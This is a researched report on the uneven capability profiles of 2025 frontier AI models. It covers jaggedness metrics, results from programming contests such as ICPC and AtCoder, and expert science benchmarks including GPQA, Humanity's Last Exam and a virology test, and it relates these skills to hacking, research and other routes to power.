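# The uneven capabilities of 2025's frontier AI models in skills that bring power

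## What an uneven capability profile is and how it is measured

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, have different strengths and weaknesses from people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.2 correct answers out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students who qualify in an earlier round. Contestants average 6.24. The same model solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples and applying it to a new grid. People average 64.2%. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, presents these two results together as an example of a jagged, or uneven, model.

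A capability profile lists a model's scores across many skills, with a human score for each. The profile is jagged if the model's strengths and weaknesses are very different from people's. Individual people are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people. Groups also have strengths and weaknesses. For example, most adults can follow a conversation in a noisy room, but few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a group would count as smooth, whatever its overall level.

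People's abilities are uneven too, but those who do well in one broad mental ability tend to do well in the rest, so an interviewer can ask a candidate about a few things and guess at many more. Mitchell (2026) argues in *Jagged Intelligence* that this inference often fails for AI, which can excel at one problem and fail at a similar one. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in autumn 2025 that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

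### Origins of the idea

Engineers met this pattern decades before language models. By 1965 computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, but the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the robots did worse than a six-month-old child. Computer scientists now use the term Moravec's paradox for the finding that seeing and moving take a computer far more work than reasoning that people find hard.

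*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, introduced the word "jagged" for uneven AI capabilities in 2023. It studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On a product-innovation exercise, consultants who used GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks than those without AI, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

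The other exercise was a brand-strategy case whose answer depended on both a spreadsheet and hints in interview notes. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the hints, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. Both exercises resembled the consultants' daily work, and nothing indicated which one was safe to hand over to GPT-4.

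Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and another cofounder of OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a July 2024 post. His example was that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but still get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase*, O'Toole's (2026) note on the term's history, records that Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and that Karpathy then wondered whether he had come across it before.

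By April 2025 Mollick was describing two new models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, as "Jagged AGI", in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full breadth of human mental ability. Mollick meant that the models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that finding those areas often took a human expert. Researchers have since applied "jagged" to other irregularities. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several, such as larger models that do worse on certain tests and accuracy that falls as a model reasons for longer.

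### The models of 2025 and some basic terms

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI released o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic's main models of the year were Claude Opus 4 (May), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November). Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January.

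All of these are large language models, programs that first learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. A further stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, made the 2025 generation different. In this stage, the model attempts a mathematics question or a programming exercise many times. An automatic check marks each attempt, for instance by running the program against a set of tests, and training then makes the steps behind the successful attempts more likely. In a year-end review that Willison excerpted in December 2025, Karpathy explained that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

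Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* credits this stage with most of the year's progress. Laboratories gave it computing power they had meant for the first stage, so models stayed about the same size but trained for much longer on checkable problems. Users could also get better answers by letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI's o1 had demonstrated the method in late 2024, but Karpathy puts the turning point at o3. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* notes that fields with clear right answers gained more from the method than writing or consulting did. The method is therefore one possible cause of the unevenness.

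A model's context window is the text and images it can take into account at one time. An agent is a model that uses tools to finish a task in steps. For example, it might search the web, edit a file, run a program and read the error message before trying again. An agent's scaffold is the software that gives it tools and some form of memory, and runs it in a loop. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

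The same model can score very differently in two scaffolds, so it matters exactly what a benchmark measured. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that this makes a model appear to become more intelligent when someone improves its software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Morris and colleagues take a simpler approach and compare the bare model with people who also have no tools.

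### Choosing the people to compare with

The human baseline is the score of the people with whom a model is compared, so a model can beat one group and lose to another. Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, almost eleven points above the human average. If human scores are normally distributed, about a third of people do better than the model, and the best of them do much better. On the AIME, a mathematics contest, a model with 6 correct answers would score just below the average contestant but above nearly any adult chosen at random.

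Burnell and colleagues propose comparing models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, which suits questions about general intelligence. For skills that affect safety, Morris and colleagues think it is more useful to compare models with people who do the task for a living, such as expert programmers when the concern is cyberattacks. Which group to use depends on what one wants to know about power. A model that beats the average adult may let people do tasks they lack the skill for, but an organisation that already employs specialists gains little new ability until the model matches those specialists or does their work faster or more cheaply.

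*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in designing experiments, sets an even higher baseline. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. The 24 experts were paid to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. The best of several attempts is harder to beat than the average expert's attempt, and the difficulty increases as more people try. Two benchmarks can therefore both report a comparison with "experts" but use quite different baselines.

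Test conditions matter as much as which people the AI is compared with. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, the top agents scored roughly four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans outscored the agents two to one, according to Stanford figures that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites. Reporting either result without its time limit would be misleading.

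Many baselines also rest on very few people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to report at least the number of participants and their qualifications, because small samples give noisy averages.

### A formula for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues turn a profile into a single number in two steps. First they convert the model's score on each task into a z-score:

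z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely human scores spread around their mean, so z is the model's lead or deficit in units of ordinary human variation. On some tasks a computer is so far ahead that its z would outweigh all the others. The method therefore clips z at a limit, for example 3 in either direction. A z of 3 or -3 corresponds to roughly the top or bottom tenth of a percent of people.

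The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

J = √( average of (z − mean z)² )

J is zero when the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. It cannot exceed the clipping limit.

On the AIME, the human mean is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro has a z-score of (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, its z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. If human scores are normally distributed, the model ranks in about the top 2 or 3% of contestants in mathematics and about the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning.

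| Model | z, contest mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro was both better at the two tasks and smoother, since it improved far more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues present the two tasks only as an illustration of the method. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, and a different pair could have given the opposite result.

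The example also shows how much J depends on the tests. A perfect score gives z = 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that made no mistakes on either would still have a J of 0.47. The baselines are also mismatched, because AIME contestants, unlike the puzzle-solvers, are a select group. Average adults would solve few AIME problems, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with them, it would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its J would rise to about 2.0 with no change in the model.

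Burnell and colleagues would instead report, for each ability, the percentage of people the system outperforms. Percentiles don't require clipping or assuming a bell curve. The profiles in their paper are hypothetical examples of such measurements.

### GPT-5 across ten abilities

The best-known broad profile of a 2025 model comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. They score models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, using tasks like those in human intelligence tests.

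| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

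GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, so it could not remember on Tuesday what a user had taught it on Monday. Some of its other low marks need careful interpretation. "Speed" covers ten small tests, including reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, and GPT-5 got its three points for reading, writing and doing sums quickly. Graders also have to use judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could reach different totals.

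The 57% total gives all ten abilities equal weight, so a point gained in one makes up for a point lost in any other. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried stricter ways of averaging the same profile. The ordinary average lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, drops sharply when any score is very low, and the harmonic mean drops even more. Fourati averaged the results across the whole range of means from the ordinary to the harmonic. This lowered GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in the first version of the Hendrycks paper, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

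Most of that drop comes from the single zero, in memory storage. Fourati also simulated a model that scores 30% there and the same everywhere else. In the published profile, that change raises the ordinary average by three points, to 60%, and the geometric mean to about 54%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati sets a tiny minimum for every score, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the minimum chosen.

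Whether 57% or 24% is the fairer figure depends on the job. A strict average suits work that draws on every ability at once, like running a company for a year, but it is a poor guide to a five-hour programming contest, where being unable to form lasting memories does not hurt performance.

Averages can also mislead about a single skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with some short, safe spans and some long, weak ones. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into a model's weak spots more often than a count of those spots would suggest, and they usually cannot see where they are. The paper is theoretical and not based on measurements of real systems,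 but it offers one explanation for why a model with excellent benchmark scores can keep surprising people with its failures.

### Routes to power

General mental abilities are only part of what matters for power. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so their profile has no entry for breaking into a bank's computers or flying a drone. Morris and colleagues suggest that a profile can list practical skills instead, which are easier to connect with real uses, though which skills to include is partly a matter of choice.

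A route to power is a way of turning skill into control over money, people, weapons, computers or territory. Seven of them cover most of the ground:

- **Hacking**: breaking into computers to steal money or information, or to take over the machines.
- **Persuasion**: winning support and steering what people do.
- **Weapons and technology**: inventing or building things that give a military or surveillance advantage.
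- **Earning money**: doing work or trading at a profit, and spending the proceeds on the other routes.
- **Speeding up AI research**: building better AI, which can then improve every other skill on the list.
- **Physical force**: moving and handling things in the world, for example with robots.
- **Strategy**: pursuing distant goals and overcoming opposition on the way.

The list is based on the "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, summarises his six as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The list here adds physical force. Bostrom treated military force as a product of technology research, but in 2025 AI models were much better at helping to design machines than at operating them, so the two skills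 need separate entries.

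## Programming contests: the ICPC and AtCoder finals

Hacking, earning money and speeding up AI research all depend on writing software. In 2025, programming contests made it possible to compare frontier models directly with some of the world's best programmers, on new problems and under time limits.

### Two kinds of contest

In an algorithmic contest, every problem has an exact answer. Contestants read a description of the problem and submit a program, which an automatic judge runs on test inputs they have not seen. The program scores only if it passes every test within fixed time and memory limits. ICPC's (2025) rules for its World Finals, the world championship for university teams, limited each program to 2 gigabytes of memory and set a separate time limit for each problem.

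Heuristic contests use problems so large that nobody can compute the perfect answer, and the program with the best approximate answers wins. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) gives an example from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The program must choose 50 of 1,000 food orders and plan as short a delivery route as it can, out of roughly 10^200 possibilities. The contest list in *ALE-Bench* (2025) shows that AtCoder's short heuristic contests usually last four hours and its long ones about 200 hours or more.

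Many contestants use simulated annealing, in which a program starts with a plan and repeatedly makes random changes. It keeps changes that improve the score, and early on it also keeps some that lower it, so that it does not get stuck with a mediocre plan that no small change can improve.

### The ICPC World Finals of September 2025

At the ICPC finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, on September 4, 2025, 139 teams of three students had five hours to solve twelve problems. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved, with ties broken by lower total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the correct submission, plus 20 for each earlier wrong one. On ICPC's final scoreboard, St. Petersburg State University finished first with 11 problems solved, and the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved 10 each.

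OpenAI and Google DeepMind entered AI systems separately from the students. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it first. Google's, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10, eight of them within 45 minutes. Tokyo's team also solved 10, but its total time was 1,116 minutes to Gemini's 677, so *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) places Gemini second among the university teams. The two problems that Gemini missed were each solved by at least one of those teams.

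Both systems had the students' five-hour limit, and both could run the code they wrote. Google's system worked online from a remote site and started ten minutes after the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system received the same PDF of problems as the teams and sent its programs to an official judge. An OpenAI researcher confirmed, in a statement that Willison recorded, that the system had no internet access. Google reports that ICPC confirmed its solutions as complete and accepted, but that the review did not cover the system, the underlying model or how Google ran them. The evidence that the programs were correct is therefore strong, but the account of how the systems produced them comes from the companies.

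OpenAI combined two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental one, and says it trained neither specifically for the ICPC. Both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, each on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest on the ninth. GPT-5 was already on public sale, so most of the winning ability was available to anyone. But without the experimental model to choose among its programs, GPT-5 might have submitted some wrong ones first.

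### How Gemini solved Problem C

In the first half hour, Gemini solved Problem C, which no university team solved. In this problem, a factory pours liquid into a network of stations, ducts and reservoirs. At each station, the operator can divide the incoming liquid among the outgoing ducts in any proportions. Each duct passes fixed percentages on to lower stations or reservoirs and may lose some. The aim is to give the worst-supplied reservoir as much as possible. A network can have up to 10,000 stations, 20,000 ducts and three reservoirs, and the program must finish within 12 seconds.

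Lin and Cheng describe Gemini's method in outline, and *ICPC 2025*, an online archive of contest problems, works through a very similar one. One of the problem's two sample networks is small enough to solve by hand. It has one station, two reservoirs (call them A and B) and three ducts:

- Duct 1 delivers 50% of its liquid to A and loses the rest.
- Duct 2 delivers 50% to B and loses the rest.
- Duct 3 delivers 40% to A and 60% to B.

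**Priority values.** Gemini's method gives each reservoir a priority, with the priorities adding up to 1. If A has priority p, then B has 1 − p. A litre that reaches a reservoir counts for that reservoir's priority, so a litre sent down each duct is worth:

duct 1: 0.5p

duct 2: 0.5(1 − p)

duct 3: 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.2p

Once the priorities are fixed, dividing the liquid has no advantage, because every litre is best sent through the most valuable duct. In a large network, the program starts at the lowest station, calculates the value of a litre there, and reuses that figure for the stations above, so it needs only one pass through the network. Solving small parts of a problem once and building on the stored answers is called dynamic programming.

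**The minimax theorem.** The total value is a weighted average of what the reservoirs receive, so it can never be less than the smallest amount. For any choice of priorities, the highest possible total value is therefore a ceiling on the answer. With equal priorities, duct 3 is best and a litre is worth 0.5, so no setting can give both reservoirs more than 50%. Other priorities give lower ceilings. By the minimax theorem, the lowest ceiling of all is exactly the answer. Here it occurs where ducts 1 and 3 are worth the same:

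0.5p = 0.6 − 0.2p, so p = 6/7 and the value is 3/7, or about 42.86%

Sending 2/7 of the liquid down duct 1 and 5/7 down duct 3 does give each reservoir 3/7.

**Nested ternary search.** A large network has too many ducts for this algebra, so the program searches for the priorities that give the lowest ceiling. As the priorities vary, the ceiling has no local minimum other than the lowest one, so ternary search can find it. The search compares the ceiling at two points, one third and two thirds of the way along the range. The minimum cannot lie in the outer third next to the higher of the two, so the program discards that third and repeats. After 46 rounds, less than a hundred-millionth of the range is left. The priorities of three reservoirs sum to 1, so the program has to choose only two. It runs a complete search over one for each value it tries of the other.

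These are all standard techniques. The hard part was seeing that a question about dividing liquid could become a search over priorities. The comparison with the students needs some care, because the 139 teams made only four submissions to Problem C in total, compared with 130 to Problem A. Most teams either didn't attempt Problem C or never had a program worth submitting.

### Proposing, running and revising programs

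Several Gemini agents worked on each problem. Each proposed a solution, ran it with tests in a terminal, and revised it based on all the agents' attempts. Running a program reveals mistakes that are easy to miss when reading it. A wrong answer on a sample input suggests a flaw in the method, and a slow run on a very large input means the program will exceed the time limit. Google had also trained Gemini by reinforcement learning on very difficult programming problems, so it learned to use such results.

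This loop gets even more feedback in heuristic contests, because each run produces a score and any improvement counts. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built its ALE-Agent for these contests. The first version used Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions about common contest techniques, and software that generated hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in four hours, while an AI system can make about 100 revisions.

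In May 2025 ALE-Agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live four-hour contest, and it came 154th in another. Sakana AI tested it on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 past AtCoder problems, where it performed at the level of the top 6.8% of human contestants. Other leading models repeatedly refined their programs for four hours without ALE-Agent's scaffold, the software built around its underlying model. They reached only about the middle of the human field, so much of ALE-Agent's advantage came from the scaffold.

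### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

The heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals invites twelve of the world's best contestants. In July 2025, they competed for ten hours against a model from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. The single problem was to write a program that steered robots across a 30-by-30 grid in as few moves as possible. Contestants could resubmit every five minutes, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025).

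OpenAI's model worked without human help and led for most of the day. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI engineer who competes as Psyho, overtook it near the end, but the model beat the other eleven finalists. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The provisional margin was 5.5%, according to a post by Dębiak quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025). The contest's administrator, Yoichi Iwata, said the model was excellent at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity".

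OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithmic division of the AtCoder finals that July, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Less than two months later, OpenAI got its perfect score at the ICPC. The two contests have different human baselines, since ICPC teams consist of students while AtCoder finalists are among the best programmers of any age. The AtCoder problems also take more thought and less code.

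ALE-Agent beat 804 people to win a four-hour contest on December 14, 2025. The task was to plan production in a factory where some machines made apples and others made more machines. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, and that the run cost about $1,300.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected contestants to explore many broad plans first and then refine the best with simulated annealing. Small changes rarely lead from one broad plan to a better one, because the plans in between score worse. ALE-Agent added changes that rebuilt large parts of the 500-step plan at once. It also counted machines as valuable before they were running, which favoured early investment. Nochide had thought the problem would be hard for language models and was stunned by the result. Nochide still judged people better at the reasoning behind the initial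 plan, and credited the win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. The result was also unusually good for the agent, whose rating across all its contests corresponded to 66th place among active contestants.

By July 2026 OpenAI's system could beat the AtCoder finalists in both divisions. The heuristic final now lasted two days, and the organisers had picked a problem they thought would suit people. Dębiak said OpenAI's system "completely demolished" the human competitors, and guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

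In the algorithmic final, the system solved all five problems in seven hours. It scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved problem C or E. The system needed about three hours for problem D and longer for E, after several failed attempts. In tests on earlier contests, it had usually finished everything in under an hour. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as one model with a small amount of software that let it use more computing power during the contest. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

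### What a win means for real software

One objection to the ICPC results is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they took. Google's account gives no figure, and OpenAI's researchers gave none when they described their run. This doesn't affect whether the programs were correct, since the judge applies the same tests however much computing power was used. But it leaves open how much it would cost others to repeat the results, and so how much this ability would add to anyone's power. The best public figure is the $1,300 spent on ALE-Agent's run, though that was for a different kind of contest, held by AtCoder. It comes to about $325 an hour, more than most programmers earn, so in 2025 such a system was attractive more for its skill than its price. Falling prices and the use of parallel copies may change that.

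A second objection is that contest problems are short, self-contained and automatically checked. The full statement of Problem C, with both samples, takes up two pages and specifies exactly what counts as correct. ALE-Agent's record in early 2025 supports this objection. It did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones, sometimes could not fix its own bugs, and kept polishing code that hardly affected the score. On the other hand, OpenAI's system got 11 ICPC problems right on the first submission, so it solved those without the judge's feedback. The 2026 finals then showed that such systems could keep making progress on one problem for many hours, although each problem still came with complete instructions and a score.

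Most professional developers have to find out what users want, change large programs that other people wrote, and avoid faults that may appear only months later. Contests test none of this, so success on longer software work has to be measured separately. Contest skills carry over best to jobs that resemble contest problems, such as planning delivery routes or scheduling a factory. AtCoder bases many of its heuristic problems on that kind of work, and a better schedule can save a company money immediately.

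The link between contest skill and hacking is weaker. An attacker must find a mistake in someone else's program, often without seeing its code, and then exploit it without being noticed. Eight wrong submissions before a correct one add 160 minutes to an ICPC team's total time, whereas eight failed attempts to break into a bank could alert its security staff. Contest skill is most useful to attackers who have their own copy of the target software, because they can test an attack privately as often as they like and see at once whether it works.

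## Expert knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting

Developing new technology or weapons takes expert knowledge and the practical skill to use it. In 2025 researchers tested frontier models on exam questions and on written accounts of failed experiments, and one team gave the models to novices in a working laboratory. The models beat specialists on most of the written tests, but they helped the novices much less than one would expect from those scores.

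### Graduate-level science questions

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, choosing questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. According to figures cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, specialists with PhD-level training scored 65% in their own field, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* notes that skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, even with web access. The best model of 2023 scored 39%.

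Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, where the expert baseline is 69.7%. *GPQA*, a page of test results from December 2025, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 92.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71.7% and GPT-5.1 at 65.2%. Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and GPT-5.1 took two, so the gap between them probably reflects reasoning time more than knowledge.

The human scores also show how narrow expertise is. People answering questions outside their field, such as a physicist answering biology questions, scored about half as well as specialists. Gemini 3 Pro missed only about 14 questions across all three subjects.

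By autumn 2026, GPQA Diamond could no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, recorded 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers. Vals AI, another testing company, had stopped running the test on new models. Its *GPQA Diamond* page, updated in September 2026, lists three models between 94.7% and 95.5%.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

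Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is much harder. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) describe its 2,500 questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The questions came from nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and others with graduate degrees. About 41% are mathematics. The rest cover a wide range of subjects. One is about how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating an inscription from a Roman-era tombstone.

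Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam competed for $500,000 in prizes, and the organisers considered only questions that the leading models of the time answered incorrectly. The low initial scores were therefore partly a result of this selection. OpenAI's o1, one of the models used to filter questions, scored 8.0%. Among models released later, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%.

Nobody is an expert in over a hundred subjects, so HLE has no single human baseline like GPQA's. Its answer key is also uncertain. The organisers had students from leading American universities solve samples of the questions, and took any disputes to the question's author. They estimate that experts disagree with the listed answer on 15.4% of questions, so a realistic top score is nearer 85% than 100%.

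*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, found more problems. It confirmed 668 questions as published, repaired 1,143 and left the remaining 689 unresolved. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, but others changed the answer. One question asked how often a language model would accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, and a model that gave it would have been marked wrong.

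The repairs raised every model's score in results from February 2026. Calibration error, in the last two columns, measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repaired | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
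| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |

Several models helped to check the questions, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Either way, the best models of late 2025 got more than half the exam wrong.

### Wrong answers given with confidence

Models taking HLE must state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers in which it states 70% confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21.6% of answers right and had a calibration error of 72 points, the same as if it had stated about 94% confidence in every answer. GPT-5's error was 50 points, equivalent to stating about 75% confidence in every answer.

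Part of this apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key. On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because many of the confident answers originally marked wrong were correct. But calibration errors remained large across the full exam.

Calibration error is also an imperfect measure of how often models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could invent every answer and still have zero calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible error.

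One explanation for confident errors is that most tests and training methods reward guessing. If an exam gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that doesn't know the answer can earn a point only by guessing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a theoretical result that even well-calibrated language models must sometimes state falsehoods about rare facts. Specialists can catch many such errors, but novices often can't tell them from correct answers.

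### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's staff wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge, and they require written answers rather than multiple choice. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the human biology score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best exceeded it by about 60%.

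That 60% is a relative gain:

relative gain = (model's score − experts' score) / experts' score

A score 60% higher than the experts' baseline of 38%, in relative terms, is about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points. Models did even better on the troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask for advice. The best model beat the experts' baseline of 44% by almost 90% in relative terms, scoring just under 84%, a lead of nearly 40 percentage points.

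A model's relative gain over experts looks largest where the experts do badly. If experts score 20%, a model that scores 40% is "100% better" but still wrong more often than right. If experts score 64%, even a perfect score is only 56% better.

Because the questions are private, models probably hadn't seen the answers in training, but outsiders also can't check the questions. Language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that checking such graders is still a major task.

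The Institute also tested advice based on photographs, since a novice may not know how to describe a problem in words. The photographs showed, for example, a contaminated dish or an instrument's display. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first outscored the experts in mid-2025.

Models did worse when they had to complete a whole design. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to turn them into a finished design. For example, they put parts in the wrong order.

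### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) compares models with people who specialise in the methods being tested. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the test with practising virologists. They had an average of almost six years of research experience, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, along with a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

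To set the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they said they knew best. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it beat 94% of the virologists when compared on each one's own set of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the virologists.

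The format helps explain why experts scored so low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions that present between 4 and 10 statements and require the solver to identify all the true ones. If a virologist judges each statement correctly 75% of the time, the chance of getting a five-statement question right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Experts could therefore know a lot and still score 22%.

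The test's correct answers are those that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have learned from so many specialists' writing that they are good at predicting what experts would agree on. A virologist with an unusual problem can similarly ask several colleagues, but the test did not allow this. On a few questions, the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, and SecureBio notes that such differences make further progress harder to measure.

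Few virologists were using this help in early 2025. SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none used language models in their work.

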